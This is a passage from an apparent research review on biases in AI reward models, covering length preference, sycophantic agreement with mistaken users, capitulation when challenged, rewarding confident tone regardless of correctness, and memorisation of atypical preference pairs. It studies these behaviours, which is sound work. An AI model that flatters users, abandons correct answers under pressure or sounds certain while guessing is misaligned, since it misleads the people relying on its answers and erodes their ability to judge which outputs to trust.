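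A reward model that appears to penalise length may instead be less able to assess long solutions, which are harder to check, and so give them more middling scores. Fein and colleagues' other results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. They could tell almost perfectly from the recent models' internal activity whether a solution was concise or verbose, although a model can represent something that does not affect its score. They also removed from that activity the direction that separated verbose solutions from concise ones. In three of the four recent models, accuracy on verbose solutions then rose significantly, in AllenAI's case from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while accuracy on concise ones barely changed. The direction was therefore lowering the scores of correct solutions, though it may represent something like tediousness rather than word count.

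Length still affects these models' scores, but they favour shorter answers. In the formula r = c q + w f, developers who train against long answers can push the weight w below zero. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. A link between length and correctness in maths may also have contributed. In their sample, the incorrect solutions were slightly longer than the concise correct ones, so brevity may be a weak sign of a correct solution, which a reward model could have learned.

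The more important difference between the old model and the new ones is in c. On this task, the DeBERTa model shows no sign of tracking correctness. When two solutions come from the same writer and have nearly the same length, the recent models pick the correct one in 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, which is hard to explain by surface features alone. They seem to represent something close to correctness, at least in school maths, but length seems to interfere with it. The mixed account predicts this, except for the sign of the weight.

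### When length should count

When we call an effect of length a bias, we assume that length should not have had that effect. Whether we are right depends on how length is related to helpfulness in that case, and it can be related in three ways.

Length is part of what makes an answer helpful when the user needs an answer of a particular length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff. The right answer could be a few sentences or several pages, depending on such things as whether the user is reading on a phone or a laptop. The user can remove this ambiguity by asking for 300 words or fewer.

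The same paper uses this to make training pairs. It takes a pair in which the longer answer won and adds to the prompt a word limit between the two lengths. If the answers have 80 and 150 words and the limit is 100, the longer answer now loses because it breaks the limit, although neither text has changed. Such pairs would also make a good test of a reward model. A model that represents how well an answer serves the user should reverse its ranking when the limit is added, whereas one that adds up features of the text with fixed weights could not, because those features are the same.

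Length is evidence of helpfulness when it reflects something else that makes an answer helpful, usually the amount of useful information in it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the quality of an answer as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length.

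To separate the effect of length from that of information, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same 805 instructions in various styles and then judge each version against its ordinary answers. One version repeated an ordinary answer three times, which added length but no information, and it won less than half of its comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly, while answers that covered the relevant points more thoroughly did well. Length alone was therefore not enough to make GPT-4 prefer an answer. Zhao and colleagues' measurements of reward models are consistent with this. Scores rose steeply with length among short answers, flattened out among long ones, and in some cases declined slightly for the longest. We would expect this pattern if the first hundred words of an answer usually add more than the fifth hundred.

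Hu and colleagues ran ten reward models on detailed, ordinary and concise answers, and on average all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. People who compared the same answers ranked the styles in the same order. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones in 61.6 per cent of comparisons, while concise answers did so in only 10.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues call the reward models' preference length bias, but their human results make that doubtful, because the simplest explanation for the agreement may be that the detailed answers were better. Length alone also doesn't explain why the concise answers lost. When Hu and colleagues compared them with answers from the same range of lengths, people still preferred the concise ones only 29.6 per cent of the time, so the instruction to be brief had probably made them worse in other ways.

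Hu and colleagues' experiments are better supported than their division into desirability and information mass. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is given the instruction, and an unpredictable text may be useless. They define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the answer, so any loss that information mass cannot explain can be attributed to low desirability. It is therefore hard to see what result would have refuted the theory, though the result for the answer repeated three times is good evidence even without it.

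If length is only evidence of helpfulness, and not part of it, it becomes redundant once the answers themselves can be judged. A librarian choosing between two unopened manuals may sensibly take the thicker one, but once she has read both, their thickness should no longer influence her. A reward model receives the full text of both answers, so it is in the position of the librarian who has read the manuals, provided it can judge the content. Where it can't, as with the DeBERTa model and school maths, length may be the best clue available.

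Length is a spurious signal when it correlates with the chosen answers for reasons unrelated to helpfulness. The RLCD data may be an example. Its chosen answers are longer in 63.1 per cent of pairs, the highest rate of the three datasets, even though there were no annotators who might have favoured longer answers. A language model told to be unhelpful presumably writes less, and how much less may depend on the wording of the instruction. Some of the shorter answers will also be less informative, so the correlation is probably partly accidental and partly due to real differences in helpfulness.

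Favouring longer answers is most clearly a mistake when the extra length is padding. Hu and colleagues report a case in which the user asked only whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose an answer of several hundred words, but people chose the shorter one.

### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

Researchers often measure length bias by the correlation between score and length, and it is natural to suppose that an unbiased reward model would bring it to zero. A short calculation shows why this is wrong. Let L be the length of an answer and leave aside all other surface features, so that r = c q + w L. Then

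cov(r, L) = c · cov(q, L) + w · var(L),

where cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, and var is the variance. If longer answers tend to be better, the first term is positive. The correlation can then be zero only if w is negative, which means that the model must penalise length among answers of equal quality.

Suppose each extra 100 words comes, on average, with a quality improvement worth 0.5 points. To bring the correlation between length and reward to zero, the reward model has to deduct 0.5 points per 100 words. A correct answer with 300 unnecessary words then loses 1.5 points. If being correct is worth only 1 point, a concise wrong answer scores higher. A reward model could therefore show no correlation between length and reward and still make the mistake that Fein and colleagues found in recent models.

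The correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length is a poor guide to whether the model favours longer answers. Fein and colleagues found that the four recent models' scores correlated positively with length, from 0.27 to 0.47, across a benchmark of varied prompts, although all four penalised verbosity in the maths experiment. One reason may be that some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores, which has nothing to do with how a model treats two answers to the same prompt. When they looked only at answers to the same maths question, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03, which gave no sign of a bias towards length but no sign of the penalty for verbosity either.

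Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that removing the correlation between reward and length can make a reward model worse at predicting human choices. Their ordinary reward model, trained on WebGPT, had a correlation of 0.51 with length and an accuracy of 62.2 per cent. Two existing methods for reducing length bias brought the correlation to −0.11 and −0.07, but accuracy fell to 59.1 and 57.9 per cent. Bu and colleagues then built a reward model that estimates from the prompt how much length should count. It had a correlation of −0.02 and an accuracy of 63.2 per cent. A correlation near zero can thus mean that a model ignores length everywhere or that it weights length differently depending on the prompt, and the second kind of model can be more accurate.

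However, accuracy here means agreement with annotators, who may sometimes have chosen an answer merely for its length, so part of the fall may be an improvement. Bu and colleagues also report separate results for questions they call length-sensitive and length-neutral, but they sorted the pairs by whether the chosen answer was the longer one, not by anything in the question. Any model that gives less weight to length will tend to do worse on the length-sensitive group and better on the length-neutral one, so these results can't show whether the change is an improvement.

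Their comparison of four discussion forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, is more informative. People's ratings were more strongly linked to length in some forums than in others, but the ordinary reward model relied heavily on length in all of them. We would expect this error from a model that had learned that longer answers tend to be preferred, but not when they deserve to be.

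A better target, which follows from the definition of length bias, is that equally good answers to the same prompt should get equal scores. Kim, Oh and Lee pursue something like this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* by generating pairs of answers designed to separate the quality of the content from verbosity. But it is hard to establish that two answers of different lengths are equally good. In school maths one can at least check that both are correct. In a letter of condolence or an explanation of a diagnosis, another hundred words may be padding or may be what the reader most needed, and nobody can tell which without first judging how helpful the answer is.

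## Why do reward models favour agreeable and confident answers?

Researchers can often check whether a user's claim is true more easily than whether extra length helps, so agreement is a better way than length to test how far a reward model's score depends on quality. Confident wording is also a better test than length on factual questions, because researchers can check whether the confidence was justified.

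### What people choose when an answer agrees with the user

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and reward models learn this preference from their choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the human choice from these features. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People were also more likely to choose the more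 truthful answer.

The regression, which weighted a list of features, was right on 71.3 per cent of the pairs not used to fit it, compared with about 72 per cent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. This similarity does not establish the cluster account, because two predictors can be equally accurate and right about different pairs. The list also went beyond surface features, since it included truthfulness, which GPT-4 could judge only from the content of the answers.

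The regression also gives agreement a single weight for all prompts, so it averages over users who were right and users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They had a language model judge whether each user claim was valid and rate each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). They applied this to the Anthropic data, user votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. This gave 41,783 graded instances in which the user had made at least one claim.

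| | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less agreeable, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Same gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Same gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
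| Gap in agreement that the grader judged inappropriate | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate challenges to the user | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

People preferred the more agreeable answer, but only slightly, and often most clearly when the user was right. When the grader counted only answers that endorsed something they should have challenged, this preference almost disappeared. The large exception is moral claims on Chatbot Arena. When someone describes a quarrel and wrongly insists they were blameless, voters there seem to favour the answer that agrees, while the Community Alignment annotators lean slightly the other way. The datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and annotation tasks, so this comparison can't show what causes the difference.

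Two other language models, acting as graders, also found preferred answers more agreeable in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about individual answers. One flagged 42 per cent of answers as inappropriate agreement and another flagged 31 per cent. Random grading errors push a gap towards zero, so annotators may reward flattery somewhat more than the small gaps in the last rows suggest. But only a lot of error could hide a strong general preference for flattery.

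Could reward models learn sycophancy from people who hardly reward it? Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that they could. A dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. Suppose that nine in ten users' claims are valid. Annotators choose the agreeing answer in 80 per cent of pairs when the claim is valid and in only 30 per cent when it is not. Over the whole dataset, the agreeing answer wins

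0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

of the time. A reward model that can detect agreement but not validity will therefore give agreement a lead of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points, on every prompt. For invalid claims, the annotators' choices would justify a lead of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The model ends up rewarding flattery although the annotators preferred correction.

Reward models can make the same error with length. A model that could judge validity should be able to avoid it, because the data contain exceptions to the rule as well as examples of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but did not train a reward model on them, so their suggestion still needs evidence from reward model scores.

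### Reward models and mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, to score three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a sycophantic answer that agreed with the user and argued for the misconception. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

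The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it appears. The sycophantic answers gave reasons, while the bare corrections only contradicted the user. The researchers had also chosen each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates by taking the one that a related reward model scored highest. Adding an explanation to the correction reversed most of the results, so the missing explanation must account for much of the 95 per cent figure.

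The 45 per cent figure has a different weakness. Sharma and colleagues measured a misconception's difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated it to be true. The hardest misconceptions were therefore those that a closely related language model was most likely to get wrong, and the reward model may have been unable to tell that they were false. The same may be true of the crowd workers who judged these answers without internet access, since they also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the answers did not flatter them and more probably persuaded them.

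The researchers also placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. Its parameters had not changed, which suggests that it already had some ability to distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones, and that its ordinary scores did not fully use this ability. A cluster with fixed weights could not respond in this way, though one that linked corrective-sounding answers with requests for honesty might.

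To separate ignorance from a preference for agreement, Fein and colleagues tested each of their five reward models only on questions it could already answer, meaning that it scored the right answer above all the wrong ones when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a line in which the user suggested an answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A model that scored answers only on correctness would always favour the suggested answer when it was right and never when it was wrong.

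| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The DeBERTa model sided with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Once a user had expressed an opinion, the model's scores showed no sign of tracking correctness, even on questions it had just answered correctly. The four recent models agreed with users 41 to 72 percentage points more often when the user was right. Both correctness and the user's opinion affected their scores, as the mixed account predicts.

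The right-hand column also shows that not every failure here is sycophancy. Skywork-Llama had ranked all these right answers first, yet it stopped ranking about a tenth of them first when the user suggested the same answer. Neither a preference for truth nor a preference for agreement can explain that. Any added line seems to change some of the model's rankings, and a wrong suggestion presumably has the same effect.

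The effect also varies with the subject. Skywork-Llama scored the user's wrong suggestion above the right answer in 51 per cent of school maths questions but in only 12 per cent of questions from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers. Agreement may add a fixed number of points, which could change the ranking more often in subjects where the right answer had a smaller lead to begin with. The model may also have learned to give more weight to users' suggestions on some subjects. The percentages alone cannot distinguish these explanations, since they show which answer scored higher but not by how much.

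### When training increases sycophancy

Training a chatbot on a reward model that sometimes favours flattery need not make the chatbot more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it does. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Let A be the average of e^(score/β), the factor by which the ideal policy reweights an answer, over the starting model's agreeing answers, and D the average over its correcting answers. The probability of agreement then changes by

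p(1 − p)(A − D) / (pA + (1 − p)D).

Sycophancy rises on that prompt exactly when A is greater than D. Suppose every agreeing answer scores half a point above every correcting one and β is 0.5, so that A is e times D. Training will then raise the rate of agreement from 30 to 54 per cent in one starting model, but from 1 to just under 3 per cent in another. The same flaw in a reward model therefore adds many more sycophantic answers when the starting model is undecided.

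With weak optimisation, comparing the average scores of agreeing answers and corrections is enough to predict whether training increases sycophancy, but with strong optimisation a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. Suppose all corrections score 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is so eloquent that it scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. If β is 2, A is about 1.35 and D about 1.65, so training reduces sycophancy. If β is 0.5, A is about 41 and D about 7.4, so training increases it. Sharma and colleagues found such answers, eloquent defences of misconceptions, among thousands of candidates.

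Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in average scores back to the annotators. If the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the sign of the difference depends on the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, not on how often they prefer it. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs of answers, annotators choose the agreeing one 60 per cent of the time, but in the tenth they find it so bad that they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. The average is 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average even though annotators lean towards agreement in most pairs.

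Researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others. The net effect depends on the mixture of prompts and on what the starting model tends to write.

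Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a human preference that the reward model reproduces accurately. They assume an idealised model that has unlimited data and can fit any pattern of choices. Such a model would reward agreement only where annotators do, so it could not make the mistaken generalisation in the example with valid and invalid claims. Real models have limited data, so they may both reproduce annotators' bias and generalise wrongly. But annotators were at most 2.3 points more likely to favour inappropriate agreement than to reject it, whereas the best of the five reward models favoured agreement with mistaken users on almost a quarter of the questions it could answer. The two studies used very different prompts, but it would be surprising if such a weak bias among annotators fully explained the reward model's behaviour.

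Reward can favour agreement even without human annotators, because the bias can come from the description of a good answer, before any model has learned from examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with such instructions. For 20 values they had selected as likely to cause trouble, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases when the instructions favoured the value and 36.9 per cent when they favoured its opposite. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

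### Two behaviours with one name

Researchers use "sycophancy" both for accepting a claim in a prompt and for abandoning an answer when the user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that these two behaviours have different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from five families of language models. The checkpoints included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and later versions trained to follow instructions and to produce preferred answers, but no reward models.

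For the first behaviour, the researchers put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. They measured its effect as the drop in the log-odds lead of the model's own answer over B. An effect of 2 changes an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 3, so counting only changed answers would confuse a model that ignores the user with one that started out more certain. Later training made models much more certain, often without reducing the effect.

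Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. A professor's statement influenced the models more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong, and the later versions almost always ranked the sources in the same order. But part of the effect didn't depend on trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

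The pattern was different for capitulation, which the researchers tested by replying to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its base model did. The released models gave up even their most firmly held answers in 6 to 52 per cent of cases. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The next stage, training on preference pairs, reduced it in one model family.

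The claim about capitulation is less secure. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also challenged models that had answered correctly. Their base models switched to a wrong answer in 59 to 78 per cent of cases, more often than the same models after supervised fine-tuning. The challenges escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations, and language models judged the free-form answers. Yao and colleagues used only an objection without reasons and took a single letter as the model's answer. A base model may well keep its answer after such an objection but change it after a fabricated citation. It may also simply continue the argument as plausible text, which makes any test of its behaviour in conversation hard to interpret.

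Both studies suggest that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on each of three model families, which gave nine comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy measured after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result does not show what optimising against a biased reward model would do. The example answers used in fine-tuning may also come from older chatbots that had been through preference training. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a chatbot's sycophancy came from a reward model.

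The origin matters for reward models because developers build them from language models of this kind. The suggestions in Fein and colleagues' test were claims in the prompt, which already sway base models. A reward model might therefore side with a mistaken user for either of two reasons. In the formula r = c q + w f, agreement may be a surface feature f with a positive weight w. Or the user's claim may change the model's estimate of which answer is correct, and so its estimate of q. In the second case, a model that scored answers only on their estimated correctness could still make the mistake, because it treats users' claims as stronger evidence than they are.

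Trusting users is sometimes reasonable. When AllenAI's reward model had originally preferred a wrong answer and the user suggested the right one, it switched to the right answer in 70 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which was least swayed by wrong suggestions, switched to the right answer in only 35 to 57 per cent. A model that ignored users' suggestions would lose these corrections. Fein and colleagues could not remove the harmful agreement without losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

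An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing where the suggestion comes from. If the model rewards agreement with the user, a suggestion on a note found on a desk should have little effect. If the model treats the suggestion as evidence, the note should also have an effect, and a suggestion from a user known to be unreliable should have less. Yao and colleagues tested language models with suggestions like these, and the same sentences would work with a reward model. While both explanations remain possible, frequent agreement with mistaken users is weaker evidence against the core account than a preference for padding, because padding gives no information about which answer is correct.

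### Rewarding a confident tone

Confidence can be tested more cleanly because researchers can change how sure an answer sounds without changing what it claims. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When two versions of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, whether the benchmark had marked the answer as chosen or rejected.

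Preferring high confidence is reasonable for the chosen answers, because a good answer deserves confidence. Reward models are wrong to apply the same preference to the rejected answers, although some of those may be correct and merely worse written. When Leng and colleagues gave the chosen answer a low confidence score and the rejected answer a high one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. They also found that language models stated higher confidence after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the models' ratings were spread over the scale before this training and clustered near the top afterwards.

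A number at the end of an answer is an unusual way to express doubt. Fein and colleagues used ordinary wording instead, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They also set out how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank the four possible answers:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ incorrect and hedged ≥ incorrect and direct.

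In the middle step, a right answer should rank above a wrong one, however confident the wrong one sounds. In the last step, a wrong answer should rank higher if it sounds unsure.

All five reward models violated this ranking. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the incorrect one direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. In school maths, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged correct answer above the direct incorrect one in only 26.5 per cent of cases. It scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct version of the same answer less than 1 per cent of the time. It must therefore have favoured the direct version on many questions where it could identify the answer as wrong.

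Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour directness less when they are unsure. They compared direct and hedged versions of the correct answer, and separated the questions that a reward model got right from those it got wrong. On the questions it got wrong, the model had scored another answer above the correct one. Those scores implied doubt about the correct answer, so the model should have preferred the hedged version. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the direct version.

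| Reward model | Maths, model right | Maths, model wrong | PlausibleQA, model right | PlausibleQA, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 78.6 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 55.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 82.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 78.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 84.6 | 23.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.2 |

In maths, the recent models nearly always preferred the direct version, however they had ranked the answer. On PlausibleQA, they preferred it less often when they had ranked the answer wrongly, and AllenAI's model usually chose the hedged version in that case. A fixed weight on confident wording cannot explain this, because the model's preference for confidence depended on whether it accepted the answer. But in maths the same model's preference hardly changed, so whatever it had learned about justified doubt did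 not extend to every subject.

Explicit confidence labels produced similar results. The researchers labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured whether each model favoured higher confidence on questions it answered correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama, 0.27 for AllenAI's model and near zero for DeBERTa. A correlation of 0.35 is much lower than a perfect link between confidence and correctness would give, but too large to dismiss. As with agreement, the best recent models are somewhat sensitive to correctness but also favour confidence regardless of it.

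### Why confidence stops being a good sign

A preference for confident answers is easy to understand, since people who know something tend to say it directly. Suppose someone is asked 100 questions, knows the answers to 80 and gets the other 20 wrong. They answer directly on 90 per cent of the questions they know and 40 per cent of those they don't. Of their 80 direct answers, 72 are right, compared with 8 of the 20 less direct ones.

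| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Hedged answers | 8 | 12 | 40% |

A judge who knew nothing about the subject would do well to trust confident answers. Unlike length, confidence can be useful even to a judge who has read both answers carefully. The answerer may have looked something up or may know more than the judge, and its tone is then the only clue to this. A reward model is often in that position when it scores the answers of a more capable language model.

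Directness is a clue to correctness only because the answerer hedges when it doesn't know. On the 20 questions it cannot answer, a direct reply is always wrong, but a judge who rewards directness will prefer that reply to an honest admission of doubt. Once training on such judgments has taught the answerer to be direct every time, 80 per cent of its direct answers are right, the same as for its answers as a whole, so people can no longer use directness to tell which answers to trust.

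One could object to the ranking that Fein and colleagues require on the ground that it rewards luck. Someone who guesses correctly and states the guess as a fact gets the highest score, although an honest answerer would have hedged. But an answerer in training does not know in advance which guesses will be lucky. Suppose hedging costs 0.3 points when the answer is right and gains 0.6 when it is wrong, which fits the ranking. For an answerer with probability p of being right, hedging pays if

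0.6(1 − p) > 0.3p,

that is, if p is below two thirds. The ranking therefore encourages an answerer to express doubt whenever its chance of being right is low enough. With the preferences that the recent reward models showed in maths, hedging nearly always lowers the score, whether the answer is right or wrong. No value of p then makes it worthwhile, and a chatbot that learns to maximise such a score will sound certain even when it is guessing.

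## Do reward models treat typical helpful answers as the rule and the rest as exceptions?

A reward model that favours long, agreeable and confident answers matches most of the choices that people make. But any large set of preference pairs contains some in which a person chose the short answer, the refusal or the hesitant reply, and training lowers the loss on these pairs too. The model can reduce that loss by learning why the person chose the answer, which would help with similar pairs later, or by memorising the pair as an isolated case. Its accuracy on the training data may be the same either way.

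### How to detect memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues used a measure called counterfactual memorisation to separate the pairs a reward model memorises from those it can rank correctly without training on them. The measure is the probability that the model ranks a pair correctly when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the difference is only 0.05, so the model hardly needed to train on the pair. If they are 0.90 and 0.20, the difference is 0.70, so the correct ranking depends almost entirely on memorisation. A pair with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10 also has a difference of 0.05, although the model never learned it, so the researchers also examined the two probabilities separately.

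The preference data came from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, about 1,400 users from 38 countries rated answers from 1 to 100, which yielded 57,900 preference pairs. The answers in the first turn of each conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The Community Alignment data consisted of 137,000 pairs from the English conversations of 770 users in India and the United States, and a single Llama model wrote all of the answers.

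The researchers drew 25 subsets from each dataset and trained one reward model on each subset. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They left out all of a user's pairs together, so a model never had to predict the choice of someone whose other choices were in its training data.

They then described each answer by 84 features, including its length, complexity, emotional tone, politeness, type of conversational move, 16 behaviours such as complying or adding a disclaimer, and three forms of sycophancy. They trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' success on a pair from the differences between its two answers, along with the datasets' information about users and models. To measure how much each feature mattered to the predictions, they used Shapley values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature. The table gives the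 average size of these contributions for PRISM.

| Group of features | Success on seen pairs | Success on unseen pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred the chosen answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, disclaimers and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
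| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

### Long answers as the rule, short ones as exceptions

The reward models ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. In PRISM, those rare pairs tended to be ones where people had chosen the shorter answer. The models depended much more on having seen those exact pairs, whereas they tended to rank even new pairs correctly when people had chosen the longer and more complex answer. Length also mattered more than twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones, as expected if the models rely on length when they haven't memorised the pair.

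A second analysis used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a small set of recurring patterns, instead of starting from a list of features. GPT-5 then described the patterns in words. The pairs that the models got right in both conditions tended to have long, neutral chosen answers that did everything the user asked. The chosen answers in the strongly memorised pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs on divisive political topics fell between these two groups, probably because the right choice depended on the user's views.

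Compliance had much the same effect as length. When only the chosen answer complied with the request, the models did well on the pair, whether or not they had trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise to answers that comply and must memorise refusals. Their detailed figures support this better for answers with disclaimers than for outright refusals. When people had chosen an outright refusal, the models did worse even on pairs they had trained on, and memorising those pairs removed only part of the difficulty. Answers in languages other than English are a clearer example of an exception. When a user had preferred such an answer, the models did much worse on unseen pairs but no worse on pairs they had trained on.

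The evidence from Community Alignment is much less clear. Refusals are very rare in it, measures of length and complexity give conflicting results, and the sparse autoencoder revealed few differences between memorised pairs and the rest. The finding about typical answers and exceptions therefore rests mainly on PRISM.

### Style, strong preferences and sycophancy

The strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given this information but could infer it from style. They ranked the language models in nearly the same order as the users did. When a user chose an answer from one of the less popular language models, the reward models did somewhat worse on seen pairs and far worse on unseen ones. Their scores seem to depend partly on how popular a language model's answers usually are. However, better language models also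 write better answers, so the analysis may attribute some effects of answer quality to the language model's identity.

Fein and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other reward models. They measured how much more predictable a text was to one language model than to a panel of others, and compared this with the rewards given to answers from 24 language models. The results suggested that the reward models favour text typical of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose answers are common in public preference data. Human annotators may be partly responsible. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that preference data favours familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias.

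The models also memorised pairs that were not exceptions. The more strongly a user had preferred the chosen answer, the better the models did on the pair after training on it, but on unseen pairs the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model would get obvious cases right without memorising them and would memorise only close ones. The training method partly explains the result for PRISM, because its loss favoured a larger gap in score where the user's ratings were further apart. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term and the researchers estimated the strength of preference from different users' choices on the same prompt.

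Some of what the models memorised had nothing to do with the answers. In Community Alignment, the models did badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as everyone else and asked about the same topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

Sycophancy explained very little in either dataset. The exception was uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. Unexpectedly, the models did worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen answer accepted the framing, so they had to memorise the cases in which people preferred such answers. In PRISM, however, answers that validated the user's feelings made unseen pairs easier. A warm tone is therefore part of the typical helpful answer in that dataset, but going along with a questionable premise is not. The overall figure is an average over all pairs, and in most of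 them the two answers did not differ in sycophancy, so its small size doesn't show that these models would resist a mistaken user.

### What the two accounts predict

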